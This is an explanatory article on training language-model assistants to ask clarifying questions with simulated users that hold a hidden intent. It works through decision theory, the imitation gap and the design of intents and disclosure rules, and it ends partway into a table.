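# Training language models to ask clarifying questions with simulated users who hold a hidden intent

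## What is a simulated user with a hidden intent?

People rarely tell a language-model assistant everything its reply should depend on. For example, someone who wants help with a cover letter may not mention which job it is for. The assistant can guess the missing information, or it can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before or while doing the task.

An assistant can learn to ask clarifying questions by practising with a simulated user (or user simulator), a program that writes the user's side of the conversation. This program is now usually a second language model. Before the conversation begins, researchers give it a hidden intent, which is a goal, preference or specification that the assistant can't see. The assistant scores well only if its work fits this intent, and it can learn the intent only through the conversation, so training that rewards high scores can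 also reward good questions.

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a user who asks for a pasta recipe. A vegetarian and a lover of traditional lasagne could type the same request. Suppose half the people who send it are vegetarian, the other half want meat, and no recipe suits both. A recipe that suits the user scores 1, and one that doesn't scores 0. Asking a question first subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. An assistant that answers at once is right half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average. An assistant that asks "Are you vegetarian?" and then writes the matching recipe scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 every time. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.4, a gain that an assistant can't match by writing better recipes without asking.

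### Who sees what

The training setup has three parts. The assistant, which is the model being trained, sees only the conversation. The simulated user sees the conversation and the intent, which here is a line of text such as "you are vegetarian". A scorer gives the finished conversation a number, and it usually sees the intent too, because it needs the intent to judge whether the answer suits the user. For example, a scorer that read only the conversation would give full marks to a flawless carbonara recipe even when the user doesn't eat bacon.

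In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built a typical simulated user with a hidden intent. They took the intents from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model read each conversation and summarised what the user wanted, such as rewriting a text concisely. The simulated user received this summary, while the assistant received only the messages, up to five from each side. Two other language models acted as judges. Each read the summary and the whole transcript, then gave a mark from 0 to 10.

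### The decision problem

Write $z$ for the hidden intent, which chance draws from a distribution $p(z)$ before the conversation starts. Write $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ for the user's messages and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ for the assistant's replies. When the assistant's turn $t$ comes, it has the conversation so far,

$$o_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_t),$$

and it picks a reply according to its policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, a rule that gives every possible reply a probability. The simulated user then writes its next message with probability $P(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z)$. The intent $z$ appears in the user's rule and not in the assistant's, and that is the whole difficulty. At the end the scorer assigns a reward $R(o, z)$ to the complete conversation $o$, and training looks for the policy with the highest average reward,

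$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(o, z)],$$

where the average runs over intents and over the randomness on both sides. In the pasta example $z$ is either "vegetarian" or "meat", each with probability ½, and $R$ is 1 or 0 for the recipe, minus 0.1 for each question.

Decision theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: a problem of acting step by step when part of the situation is out of sight. An ideal assistant would keep a running probability for each intent and update it by Bayes' rule after every message:

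$$b_t(z) \propto p(z)\, P(u_1 \mid z) \prod_{i<t} P(u_{i+1} \mid o_i, a_i, z).$$

Vegetarians and meat eaters open with the same words, so the probability that the user is vegetarian starts at ½. An honest answer to "Do you eat meat?" moves it to 1 or 0. Asking "Do you own a large pot?" leaves it at ½, because both groups answer alike, and the assistant still receives the 0.1 penalty for asking.

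The usual measure of the difference is information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty (entropy) about $z$. The diet question gains one bit and the pot question none. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) used this measure to choose questions in a small shopping task. GPT-4 played a shopper with one of ten products secretly in mind, and a second copy had to identify the product by asking yes-or-no questions. Ten equally likely products carry about 3.3 bits of uncertainty and a yes-or-no answer removes at most one, so even a perfect questioner will sometimes need four questions. With a plain prompt, the questioner asked relevant questions that yielded little information. Piriyakulkij and colleagues then had it draft eight candidate questions each time and selected the one with the largest expected gain. With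 this change, the questioner did better after three questions than the plain version after four.

All of this takes the user's rule $P$ as given. Suh and colleagues stress that the user is the assistant's environment, because the user's reactions determine what the assistant faces next. Replacing the simulated user with a person changes the decision problem, even if the intents stay the same.

An older approach treats the problem as an assistance game, in which a human and a helper act in a shared world for a shared reward, but only the human knows at the start what the reward depends on. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under different names. Because the helper's reward depends on the human's real goal and not on anyone's approval, the helper has a reason to find out what the human wants and gains nothing by merely looking useful.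 The full game is hard because each player's best move depends on the other's. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lists learning algorithms with a proof of optimal play as an open problem in earlier work. A simulated user fixes the human's behaviour, which reduces the game to a POMDP of the kind above. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved such a problem in the building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible structures as hidden goals. Real players rated the resulting helper 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for a helper that had learned by copying an expert's recorded moves and 4.0 for the expert. The AssistanceZero helper could only move about and place or break blocks, so it never asked anything in words. Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for chat, in which messages are the moves, a prompted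 language model plays a user with a task, and another model judges whether the assistant completed it.

### Three ways to train the assistant

Imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, trains a model to reproduce recorded replies. The trainer shows the model a recorded conversation up to some point and adjusts its parameters to make the reply that actually followed more probable, minimising $-\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$ over the recorded replies $a^*$. This objective does not depend on what the reply leads to. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) points out that in earlier work on conversations about images, the trainer discarded the model's answer and continued from the human's, so the model's answers never affected the conversation. Worse, the person who wrote the recorded reply may have known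 things the model cannot see, and the drop in performance that results from copying such a person is called the imitation gap.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same conversation, and training makes the preferred reply more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a model that predicts the ratings, then trains the assistant to do well by those predictions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the intermediate model. Raters usually judge one reply at a time. Andukuri and colleagues see this as a problem because it teaches the model to answer from the prompt alone. They cite Shaikh and colleagues, who found in 2023 that RLHF is associated with fewer attempts at follow-up questions.

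In reinforcement learning the model produces its own replies, collects a reward, and training raises the probability of the replies that earned more. A basic version, the policy gradient, shifts the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o),$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward so far. Replies that lead to more than the average become likelier and the rest become rarer. Take a pasta assistant that currently asks in half of its conversations. Its average reward is 0.7. Each conversation with a question earns 0.9, which is 0.2 above average. Each immediate recipe earns either 1 or 0, so it lands 0.3 above or 0.7 below, and on average 0.2 below. Over many conversations the assistant drifts towards asking, although a lucky guess, taken alone, still beats a question.

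Training a model to ask clarifying questions requires someone to answer them. A log of old conversations may not contain an answer to the question the assistant has just asked. People could answer, but they are slow and expensive, and training takes a great many conversations.

### From flight bookings to language models

Designers of telephone dialogue systems faced this problem in the 1990s. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000), treated the design of such a system as an optimisation problem, with states, actions and costs, so that a program could search for the best strategy automatically. The program needed users to practise with, and recorded dialogues were too few to replace them. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, report that collections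 of annotated dialogues held about a thousand examples, while one system of the period had on the order of $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states. A fixed collection also contains only the strategies that somebody has already tried. So researchers fitted a model of the user to the recorded dialogues, then had the system practise with that model for as many dialogues as needed.

The earliest simulators predicted the user's next move from the system's last move alone, so the simulated user had almost no intent to hide. Schatzmann and colleagues show how this could produce a traveller who is flying from New York and, when asked for a destination, names New York. The 2000 version ruled out replies that made no sense as answers to the question, but the traveller's goal could still change from turn to turn. Scheffler and Young fixed this by giving the simulated user a table of wishes (which film, which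 day, what time) that stayed the same for the whole dialogue. Pietquin then made the user's replies depend on such a table and a simple memory of what the user had already mentioned.

Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, gave the simulated user a new random goal for every dialogue. The goal consisted of constraints, such as a centrally located bar that serves beer, and requests, such as the bar's name and phone number. The simulated user kept to its goal by following an agenda, a stack of things it still had to say. The system trained against this simulated user completed more tasks and satisfied users better than a hand-written one, and its performance held up in a trial with 36 people. A fixed goal is still a simplification, an objection already made in the 2006 survey. For example, a traveller who wants a window seat may give it up on hearing that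 the aisle seats are on a much cheaper flight.

These systems chose from a short menu of actions, like "request the destination" or "verify the date", and a separate component turned the chosen action into a sentence. With guessing games over images, systems also learned to choose the words. De Vries and colleagues introduced one such game in *GuessWhat?!* (2016). Two players look at the same photograph. One of them, the oracle, knows which object is the target, and the other asks yes-or-no questions and then picks an object from a list. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), Strub, de Vries and colleagues trained an artificial questioner and oracle on the human players' dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to improve the questioner as it played with the artificial oracle. This raised task completion by 10% over training on the human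 dialogues alone.

Das and colleagues used a variant in which the questioner sees only a one-sentence caption and must work out the image behind it. After each exchange the questioner makes a numerical estimate $\hat{y}_t$ of the image $y$, and the reward is the distance by which the estimate has improved:

$$r_t = \ell(\hat{y}_{t-1}, y) - \ell(\hat{y}_t, y).$$

These rewards add up to the total improvement over the conversation, so each question gets its own share of the credit. With this reward, the questioner moved away from the human-style questions it had first copied and towards questions that its partner was good at answering. That is a success for a team of two programs, but a mixed result for an assistant that will later talk to people, because its strategy is now partly fitted to the partner's quirks.

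*Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog Agents* (Chang and Peng, 2019) models the *GuessWhat?!* game as a partially observable decision problem and trains its questioner partly by imitating artificial experts. One of the experts knew the target when it chose its questions. If the target was an apple, it might start with "is it an apple?", which is a poor question for the questioner to copy because the questioner doesn't know the target.

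Large language models made it possible to prompt a model to interview the user instead of training it to do so. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and compared several ways of learning their preferences in three areas: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. In the GATE conditions, GPT-4 gave each person questions or test cases for five minutes, then used the transcript to predict that person's judgments on new cases. These predictions were better than those based on a paragraph the users wrote themselves in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also credits speed. People found being interviewed no more demanding than writing the paragraph, and often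 less. Li and colleagues frame the aim as minimizing a weighted sum of the user's effort and the remaining disagreement between model and user. The 0.1 in the pasta example is a similar penalty on effort.

One of their participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted one that ended in .edu. The participant evidently did not start with a complete intent, whereas a simulated user's intent is written down in full from the start. Li and colleagues also replaced the people with GPT-4 playing invented personas, and found that it imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question.

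Andukuri and colleagues moved from prompting to training. In their method, one language model asks questions and another answers as a persona that the first cannot see. They then train the first model on the most useful conversations. Most simulated users for training assistants are now role-playing simulators like the one that answers here, general-purpose models instructed to act as a user. The alternative is a learned simulator, which researchers fine-tune on messages real users wrote, as Suh and colleagues did with WildChat.

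## Why does copying good answers not teach a model to ask?

Suppose a trainer collects excellent replies to people who wanted a pasta recipe, and trains an assistant to reproduce them. The assistant can learn from these replies how to write a good recipe. It won't learn to ask which recipe the user wants. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Whoever wrote a good reply often knew what the user wanted.
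2. A writer who knows what the user wants has no need to ask, so the replies contain no clarifying questions.
3. A model that fits these replies as closely as possible gives asking a probability of zero.
4. The model therefore guesses whenever it can't see what the user wants.

The argument applies most directly to gold responses, which are reference answers written by someone who could see the hidden intent. Some of its steps need qualifying for replies from other sources.

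### The best imitator tosses a coin

Suppose an expert who can see each user's diet writes the replies in the pasta example. Half of them are then vegetarian recipes and half are meat recipes. The assistant sees only the message, and it has to divide its probability between the vegetarian recipe ($q_v$), the meat recipe ($q_m$) and a question ($q_{ask}$). Imitation minimises the average of $-\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$ over the recorded replies, which here comes to

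$$L = -\tfrac12 \log q_v - \tfrac12 \log q_m.$$

The probability of asking doesn't appear in this formula, but it still matters, because the three numbers add up to 1. An assistant that asks with probability $\varepsilon$ and splits the rest evenly has a loss of

$$L = \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which is lowest at $\varepsilon = 0$. So the best-fitting imitator writes each recipe half the time and never asks. Its choice has nothing to do with the user's diet, so it scores 0.5, while asking first earns 0.9. The expert earned 1, because it got the diet for free. Of the half point between the expert and the imitator, 0.1 is the price of finding out, and imitation wastes the other 0.4.

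More data doesn't help, because another million replies would show the same even split. A larger model doesn't help either, because the message contains no information about the user's diet. Guessing succeeds more often when the split is uneven, but the imitator doesn't always choose the more common recipe. If 70% of users want meat, it writes the meat recipe 70% of the time and scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always writing the meat recipe would score 0.7, which is still below 0.9.

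Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the general version. If an expert follows the policy $\pi_E(a \mid o, z)$ and the learner can't see $z$, the best-fitting learner averages the expert's behaviour over everything $z$ might be:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, \pi_E(a \mid o, z).$$

If the expert never asks under any $z$, every term for asking is zero and so is the average.

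One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The agent starts in the middle and can see only a few steps ahead. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The agent should pick a direction, walk until it sees the end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. Instead, an agent trained to imitate the teacher steps left or right at random until it happens to see an end. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a study of the imitation gap in driving, reports the same failure in a maze, where an agent that imitates an expert who sees the whole maze never learns to explore it.

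The gap can also make an imitator lose points on average. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent faces several doors. The first has a code lock and gives 1 point. One of the unlocked doors gives 2 points, and each of the others takes away 2. The expert knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it, so its demonstrations contain nothing about the code. With four doors, an imitator opens one of the three unlocked ones at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, while an agent that had learned the code would gain 1 point every time.

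### The tiger and the treasure

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with a penalty for gathering information, which the previous two lack. The example is a variant of a classic puzzle. Treasure is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent gains 10 points for finding the treasure and loses 100 for meeting the tiger. It can also listen at the doors, but loses 1 point for doing so. In the simplest version, listening always reveals where the tiger is.

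The expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door without listening. A naive imitator doesn't have that information, so it learns to pick a door at random without listening. It meets the tiger half the time, even though the demonstrations contain no mistakes and it fits them perfectly. Its average reward is ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45, whereas listening first and then opening the right door earns 10 − 1 = 9. (These figures ignore the discount that Vuorio and colleagues apply to later rewards.)

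Their remedy is to learn the expert's goals instead of copying its actions, in three stages. First, the method infers the rewards that would explain the demonstrations, a procedure called inverse reinforcement learning. This shows that treasure is good and tigers are bad, but it shows nothing about listening, because many rewards for listening, including terrible ones, are consistent with an expert who never listens. In the second stage, the designer therefore supplies a prior, an assumption about the penalty for exploring in situations the expert never entered. Finally, the agent practises in a simulator and learns the policy that does best given its uncertainty about the doors.

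In their experiments, the agent listened for longer and found the treasure more often when this prior made listening almost as good as finding treasure, but it listened forever when the prior made the two equally good. In a larger maze, a middle range of priors produced about the same behaviour as the researchers' hand-written rewards, while an agent without the prior initially chose a door at random.

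Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem has no solution without some such prior. For the pasta assistant, someone has to supply the 0.1 penalty for a question, because no collection of recipes shows how much to penalize a question that nobody asked. Their method also requires specifying in advance where exploring is possible, and the experiments relied on an exact procedure for inferring the hidden variable. Although both are easy to provide for two doors, they are hard to provide for open-ended conversation.

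Weihs and colleagues instead train the student to imitate the teacher only when the student's own observations are enough to reproduce the teacher's action. In other situations they use reinforcement learning, which requires a reward signal during training.

### The prize and the frog

If the assistant guesses wrong, the user may object, and an assistant that still considered both diets possible could then ask. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows why an imitator may no longer consider both possible.

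One example is a game with two boxes, where one holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and opens it. A model learns from records of these games, in which every box the expert opens contains a prize. The records show the expert's choice and what was in the box, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Write $z$ for the box with the prize and $a$ for the box that someone opens. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it can apply Bayes' rule:

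$$P(z{=}1 \mid a{=}1) = \frac{P(a{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1)}{\sum_{z'} P(a{=}1 \mid z')\,P(z')} = \frac{1 \cdot \tfrac12}{1 \cdot \tfrac12 + 0 \cdot \tfrac12} = 1.$$

This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model plays instead, it picks box 1 at random, and its choice takes the place of the expert's in the record. The same calculation then makes the model certain that the prize is in box 1, though it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

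The mistake is the factor $P(a \mid z)$, which describes how an informed expert chooses. The model chose without any information about $z$, so its choice is equally likely whatever $z$ is, and the factor cancels. In the language of causal inference, the model's own action is an intervention, written $do(a)$, and not an observation:

$$P(z \mid do(a)) = P(z) = \tfrac12.$$

The chance of a prize is then ½ as well, which is right. Once the box is open, its contents $o$ do count as evidence, and the two ways of reasoning give

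$$P(z \mid a, o) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a), \qquad P(z \mid do(a), o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a).$$

An ideal assistant's belief $b_t(z)$ already has the corrected form, because it multiplies the probabilities of the user's messages and has no factor for the assistant's own replies.

In the pasta example, suppose the imitator has written a carbonara recipe. Only meat eaters received carbonara in its training data, so its estimate of the probability that this user is vegetarian falls to zero. If the user then asks whether the bacon is really necessary, the estimate stays at zero, because updating on new evidence multiplies the existing probability. The imitator has no reason to ask about the user's diet because it is already certain that the user eats meat.

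The delusion is weaker when the expert sometimes errs, but it remains. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, with an expert who played the best one 60% of the time. They show three sample runs of 20 plays for each way of reasoning. When the model treated its own past plays as evidence, it tended to repeat itself, and in two of the three runs it settled on a wrong machine. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

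Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. A language model lacks the information to identify a research paper's author, so it outputs a guess, "Maxwell". Names stated in ordinary text are usually correct, so once the guess is part of the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Ortega and colleagues expect this kind of error to do little harm when the user's messages are informative about the hidden variable, but to produce absurd dialogues when they are not.

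To train the error away, the model has to act first, and the expert, who knows $z$, then has to show what it would have done at each point. A fixed set of recordings can't provide this. If the model picks a different box from the one in the recording, the recording no longer shows what happens next, and another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a game with the prize in a different box. Ortega and colleagues stress that the problem remains even if the recordings contain every possible game.

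Another fix is to retrain the model on its own attempts. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the experts knew them. The model learned to predict that the lock would open after its last move, as it always had for the experts. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as such, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still lacked the settings that changed.

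### A corrected model still doesn't ask

Removing the delusion makes the model's beliefs honest, but it doesn't add anything to the list of things the model might do. Ortega and colleagues show that their corrected policy amounts to a well-known procedure, Thompson sampling. The model draws a possible value of $z$ at random, in proportion to how likely it currently is, and then does what the expert would do if that value were true. For the pasta assistant, this means drawing a diet and writing the recipe for it. If the user complains, the model updates its belief and writes the other recipe. The probability that it asks is

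$$P(\text{ask} \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = \sum_z P(\text{ask} \mid z, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t})\,P(z \mid do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = 0,$$

because the expert, who always knows $z$, never asks under any value of it. The beliefs on the right can be as accurate as one likes. They only decide how to weight a row of zeros.

This is a known weakness of Thompson sampling. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a set of numbered actions, exactly one of which gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1 divided by twice the winning action's number. This reward is never more than ½, but it reveals which action is the winner. Thompson sampling never chooses the extra action, because that action isn't the best under any hypothesis. It tries the ordinary actions one by one instead. With ten of them, it needs 5.5 attempts on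 average to find the winner, while the extra action identifies it in one. Clarifying questions are like the extra action, because they reveal information but nobody who already knew the answer would ask them.

Guessing and then correcting is sometimes better than asking, though. Suppose that a vegetarian who receives a meat recipe says so, and that reading a wrong recipe lowers the score by $c$. The corrected model gives the right recipe on the first attempt in half of its conversations and on the second in the rest, so it averages $1 - c/2$. Asking first averages 0.9, so it is better only if $c$ is above 0.2, which means that reading a wrong recipe is more than twice as annoying as answering a question. With ten equally likely dishes instead of two, the user would have to reject 4.5 recipes on average before getting the right one, and a single open question would clearly be better.

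### Did the writers really know?

The premise that the writer knew what the user wanted is literally true of only some training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes how about 40 contractors wrote example replies. To get the first model started, the contractors made up prompts themselves, and for some of these they also wrote the matching queries and responses. The premise holds in these cases, but many other prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors could only guess what those customers had meant, as the paper acknowledges.

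The effect on the training data was probably much the same. The contractors were told to do their best to infer the user's intent and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. So they wrote as though they knew the intent, and they skipped the prompts for which a question would have been most useful. Under the instructions for the final evaluation, raters could count asking for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing. But the reinforcement learning stage ended each episode after a single reply, so a question could never lead to a better answer.

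A probability of exactly zero is also an idealisation. Before any imitation of good replies, a language model trains on huge amounts of text in which people ask each other questions all the time. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) tested seven models on requests that left the user's intent vague, and none of them asked on more than 9%. A single prompt encouraging questions raised the rate for one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, from 1.6% to 38.4%. The paper concludes that training had suppressed the ability to ask without erasing it. (Such models have been through much more than imitation, so these numbers don't show how much of the suppression is due to imitation alone.)

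Reinforcement learning can't teach a model the value of asking if the model never asks. Weihs and colleagues make this point about the code lock. After imitating the expert, the agent would have to enter the whole code by accident before it could learn that the lock is worth opening, so it would have done better without imitation. Language models are in a better position, because a model that asks in 1.6% of conversations occasionally gets feedback on whether asking helps.

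### When imitation does teach asking

The assistant can safely copy the expert when the conversation already reveals the user's intent. If the user writes "I'm vegetarian, can I have a pasta recipe?", the expert and the assistant have the same information. A strong hint is nearly as good. Suppose the user's wording makes it 95% likely that they are vegetarian. The imitator then scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, slightly more than the 0.9 it would get by asking. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for the general case. Given a diagram of what causes what, the criterion determines whether the diagram and the demonstrations are enough for a learner to imitate an expert who observes different things.

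The more important exception is an expert who does ask questions. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) built a shopping task in which a user refers to an item and the assistant has to identify it from a list of candidates. The assistant can ask about an attribute such as brand or price, or end the task by naming an item. A correct answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each question subtracts 0.1. A scripted user answers every question truthfully.

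The expert in this task was a program that asked about whichever attribute best split the remaining candidates, and answered once only one was left. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to copy it. Before training, the model asked a question in 52% of the unambiguous conversations, where none was needed. Most of these questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. It asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous conversations. It earned 0.486 on average, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. After training, it asked questions in all of the ambiguous conversations and none of the others, matched the expert's number of questions in 98% of conversations, and earned 0.938 on average.

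Hidden knowledge causes an imitation gap only where the expert's actions depend on it. If $\pi_E(a \mid o, z)$ is the same for every $z$, averaging over $z$ changes nothing and the imitator matches the expert. The program knew which item the user meant, but it decided whether to ask based on the remaining candidates, which the model could work out from the conversation.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out that the task made it easy to know when to ask, because an unambiguous conversation had only one item on its list. Knowing when to stop was harder. The model asked the right number of questions in 89% of the conversations that needed two, but in only 67% of those that needed three or more. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern for question answering. Before training, two models almost never asked when a question was ambiguous. After imitating dialogues with clarifying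 turns, they took the right action on 68% and 71% of the ambiguous turns and got only slightly worse on the clear ones. Their final answers improved less, partly because a model can detect that information is missing and still ask about the wrong thing.

An imitator also doesn't learn what a question is worth. Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that its training counts a needless question and a wrong answer equally as failures to match the expert. If the penalty for a question in the pasta example rose from 0.1 to 0.6, asking would earn only 0.4 and the assistant should go back to guessing, but one that had copied an expert who always asked would keep asking.

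Records of mixed quality cause a subtler problem, because a question helps only if the assistant makes good use of the answer. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game. The player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond later chose a heart and lost. A model that imitates the winners will therefore usually start with a heart, although it could win every time with diamonds. Similarly, if most people in the records asked a good question and then ignored the answer, asking would look like a poor first move even in the successful records. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own wins leads to optimal play in games like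 this one, as long as the model initially gives every move some probability.

### Whose uncertainty?

Even when a dataset is full of well-judged questions, people asked them to fill gaps in their own knowledge, and the model may have different gaps. Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, studied this using CoDraw, a collection of about 10,000 games in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another tries to rebuild it. They had a model play the second role, measured its uncertainty at each turn, and used that to predict when the human players had asked for clarification. The predictions had an average precision of 0.188, not much better than the 0.142 of a random baseline.

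Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent about asking. In 2,274 games, the opening instruction mentioned an object without giving its size, which the second player needed to know. Only 23% of the replies contained a clarifying question, and only 27% of those questions were about size, so roughly 6% of the players asked for the missing detail. The others may have guessed, or hoped to hear it later. A model that imitated these players faithfully would also ask about size only about 6% of the time. Testoni and Fernández got better results by using the model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask.

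A mismatch can also arise when the demonstrator already knows the answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, took writing tasks from professionals and hid part of each brief from the assistant. To make training dialogues, they showed the complete brief to a language model and had it write a conversation in which an assistant uncovers the hidden part. Models that imitated these conversations became slightly worse at meeting the task's requirements, with GPT-4o falling from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.46. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but one likely cause is that the model writing the conversations could aim each question at something it had already read. Chang and Peng's artificial expert did the same when it opened with "is it an apple?".

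How much an imitator loses depends on how much its view differs from its teacher's. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see in a two-dimensional version of their corridor. Students learned the best policies from the teachers whose view was closest to their own.

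## What should a simulated user know, reveal and withhold?

An assistant rarely learns to ask questions from recorded replies, so it has to practise with a user who can answer. To build a simulated user, researchers give it a hidden intent and then write a disclosure rule, an instruction that sets what it may reveal and in response to what. In the notation of the decision problem, the intents make up $p(z)$ and the disclosure rule shapes $P(u_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, z)$. Together they determine which questions lead to higher reward, so a mistake in either can train an assistant to ask bad questions.

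### Where the intent comes from

The easiest way to get an intent is to make one up. Andukuri and colleagues' simulated user plays an invented persona, so the intent behind a request for pasta could be a short description of a vegetarian with little time to cook. Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) invent only the missing facts in *ToolTurns*, a test for assistants that look things up with online tools. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini wrote a deliberately vague request and two to four keywords for the details it had left out. One user has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The keywords are NBA, Los Angeles, Lakers and October. Invented intents are easy to produce in any number, but they reflect a language model's predictions of what people want.

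A hidden intent can also come from a question with several valid answers. "Where were the Olympic Games held in Greece?" could be about the ancient games, in Olympia, or the modern ones, in Athens. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) collected such answers from human annotators and from a language model's guesses, then created one simulated user for each answer. One user expects "Olympia" and another expects "Athens". Scoring is easy because the assistant's final answer either matches the expected one or doesn't. But the simulated user already knows the answer to its own question, which a real person wouldn't.

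Researchers can also start from a complete description and remove details. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did this for an assistant that asks questions before generating an image. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people, and prepared each one in four steps:

1. A language model split the description into single facts, between 20 and 45 of them.
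2. It gave each fact an importance from 0 to 1 and wrote a yes-or-no check for it, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
3. A program hid between 1 and 15 of the facts, choosing important ones more often.
4. The language model wrote a short request that contained all the other facts and none of the hidden ones.

At the end of a conversation, a judge applies each hidden fact's check to the assistant's final description of the image. The score is the share of hidden facts that the assistant recovered.

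One of these requests asks for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign, although the model had rated this fact at 0.9, the highest of the eight hidden facts. A person who wanted this picture would probably mention the horse before the birds. So the researchers know what is missing from each request, but people may leave out different details.

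Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, removed details in a similar way. Their assistant asks questions before a "deep research" system starts on a long report, when a misunderstanding could waste half an hour of work. For example, they shortened a request for the income and financial status of China's nine social strata, with a focus on the middle class, to one for the "economic situation" of the nine strata. They then added wishes that a language model derived from the rubrics used to grade the reports, so the simulated user has some wishes only because a grader rewards them.

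The remaining source of intents is a record of what real people did. Suh and colleagues used summaries of WildChat conversations, and one of the goals was to have a text rewritten concisely. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) used profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings. One profile lists a taste for war films and slapstick, three favourite directors and a limited interest in animated musicals. These intents come from real people, but they cover only what the record contains. If a conversation never touched on length, its summary won't show how long the text should be.

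### How a talkative simulated user spoils the training

Suppose the assistant in the pasta example asks, "Do you own a large pot?" A simulated user that answers only the question replies, "Yes, I do." The assistant still has to guess the diet, so it scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average. A talkative user replies, "Yes, I do, and I'm vegetarian, by the way." The assistant then writes the right recipe and scores 0.9, the same score it would get by asking about the diet. Training with the talkative user therefore encourages both questions equally, so the assistant learns to ask a question but not which question to ask.

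The problem gets worse if the simulated user mentions its diet in the opening message. Every question then incurs a 0.1 penalty and gains nothing, so the assistant learns never to ask.

| When the simulated user mentions its diet | Recipe at once | Pot question first | Diet question first |
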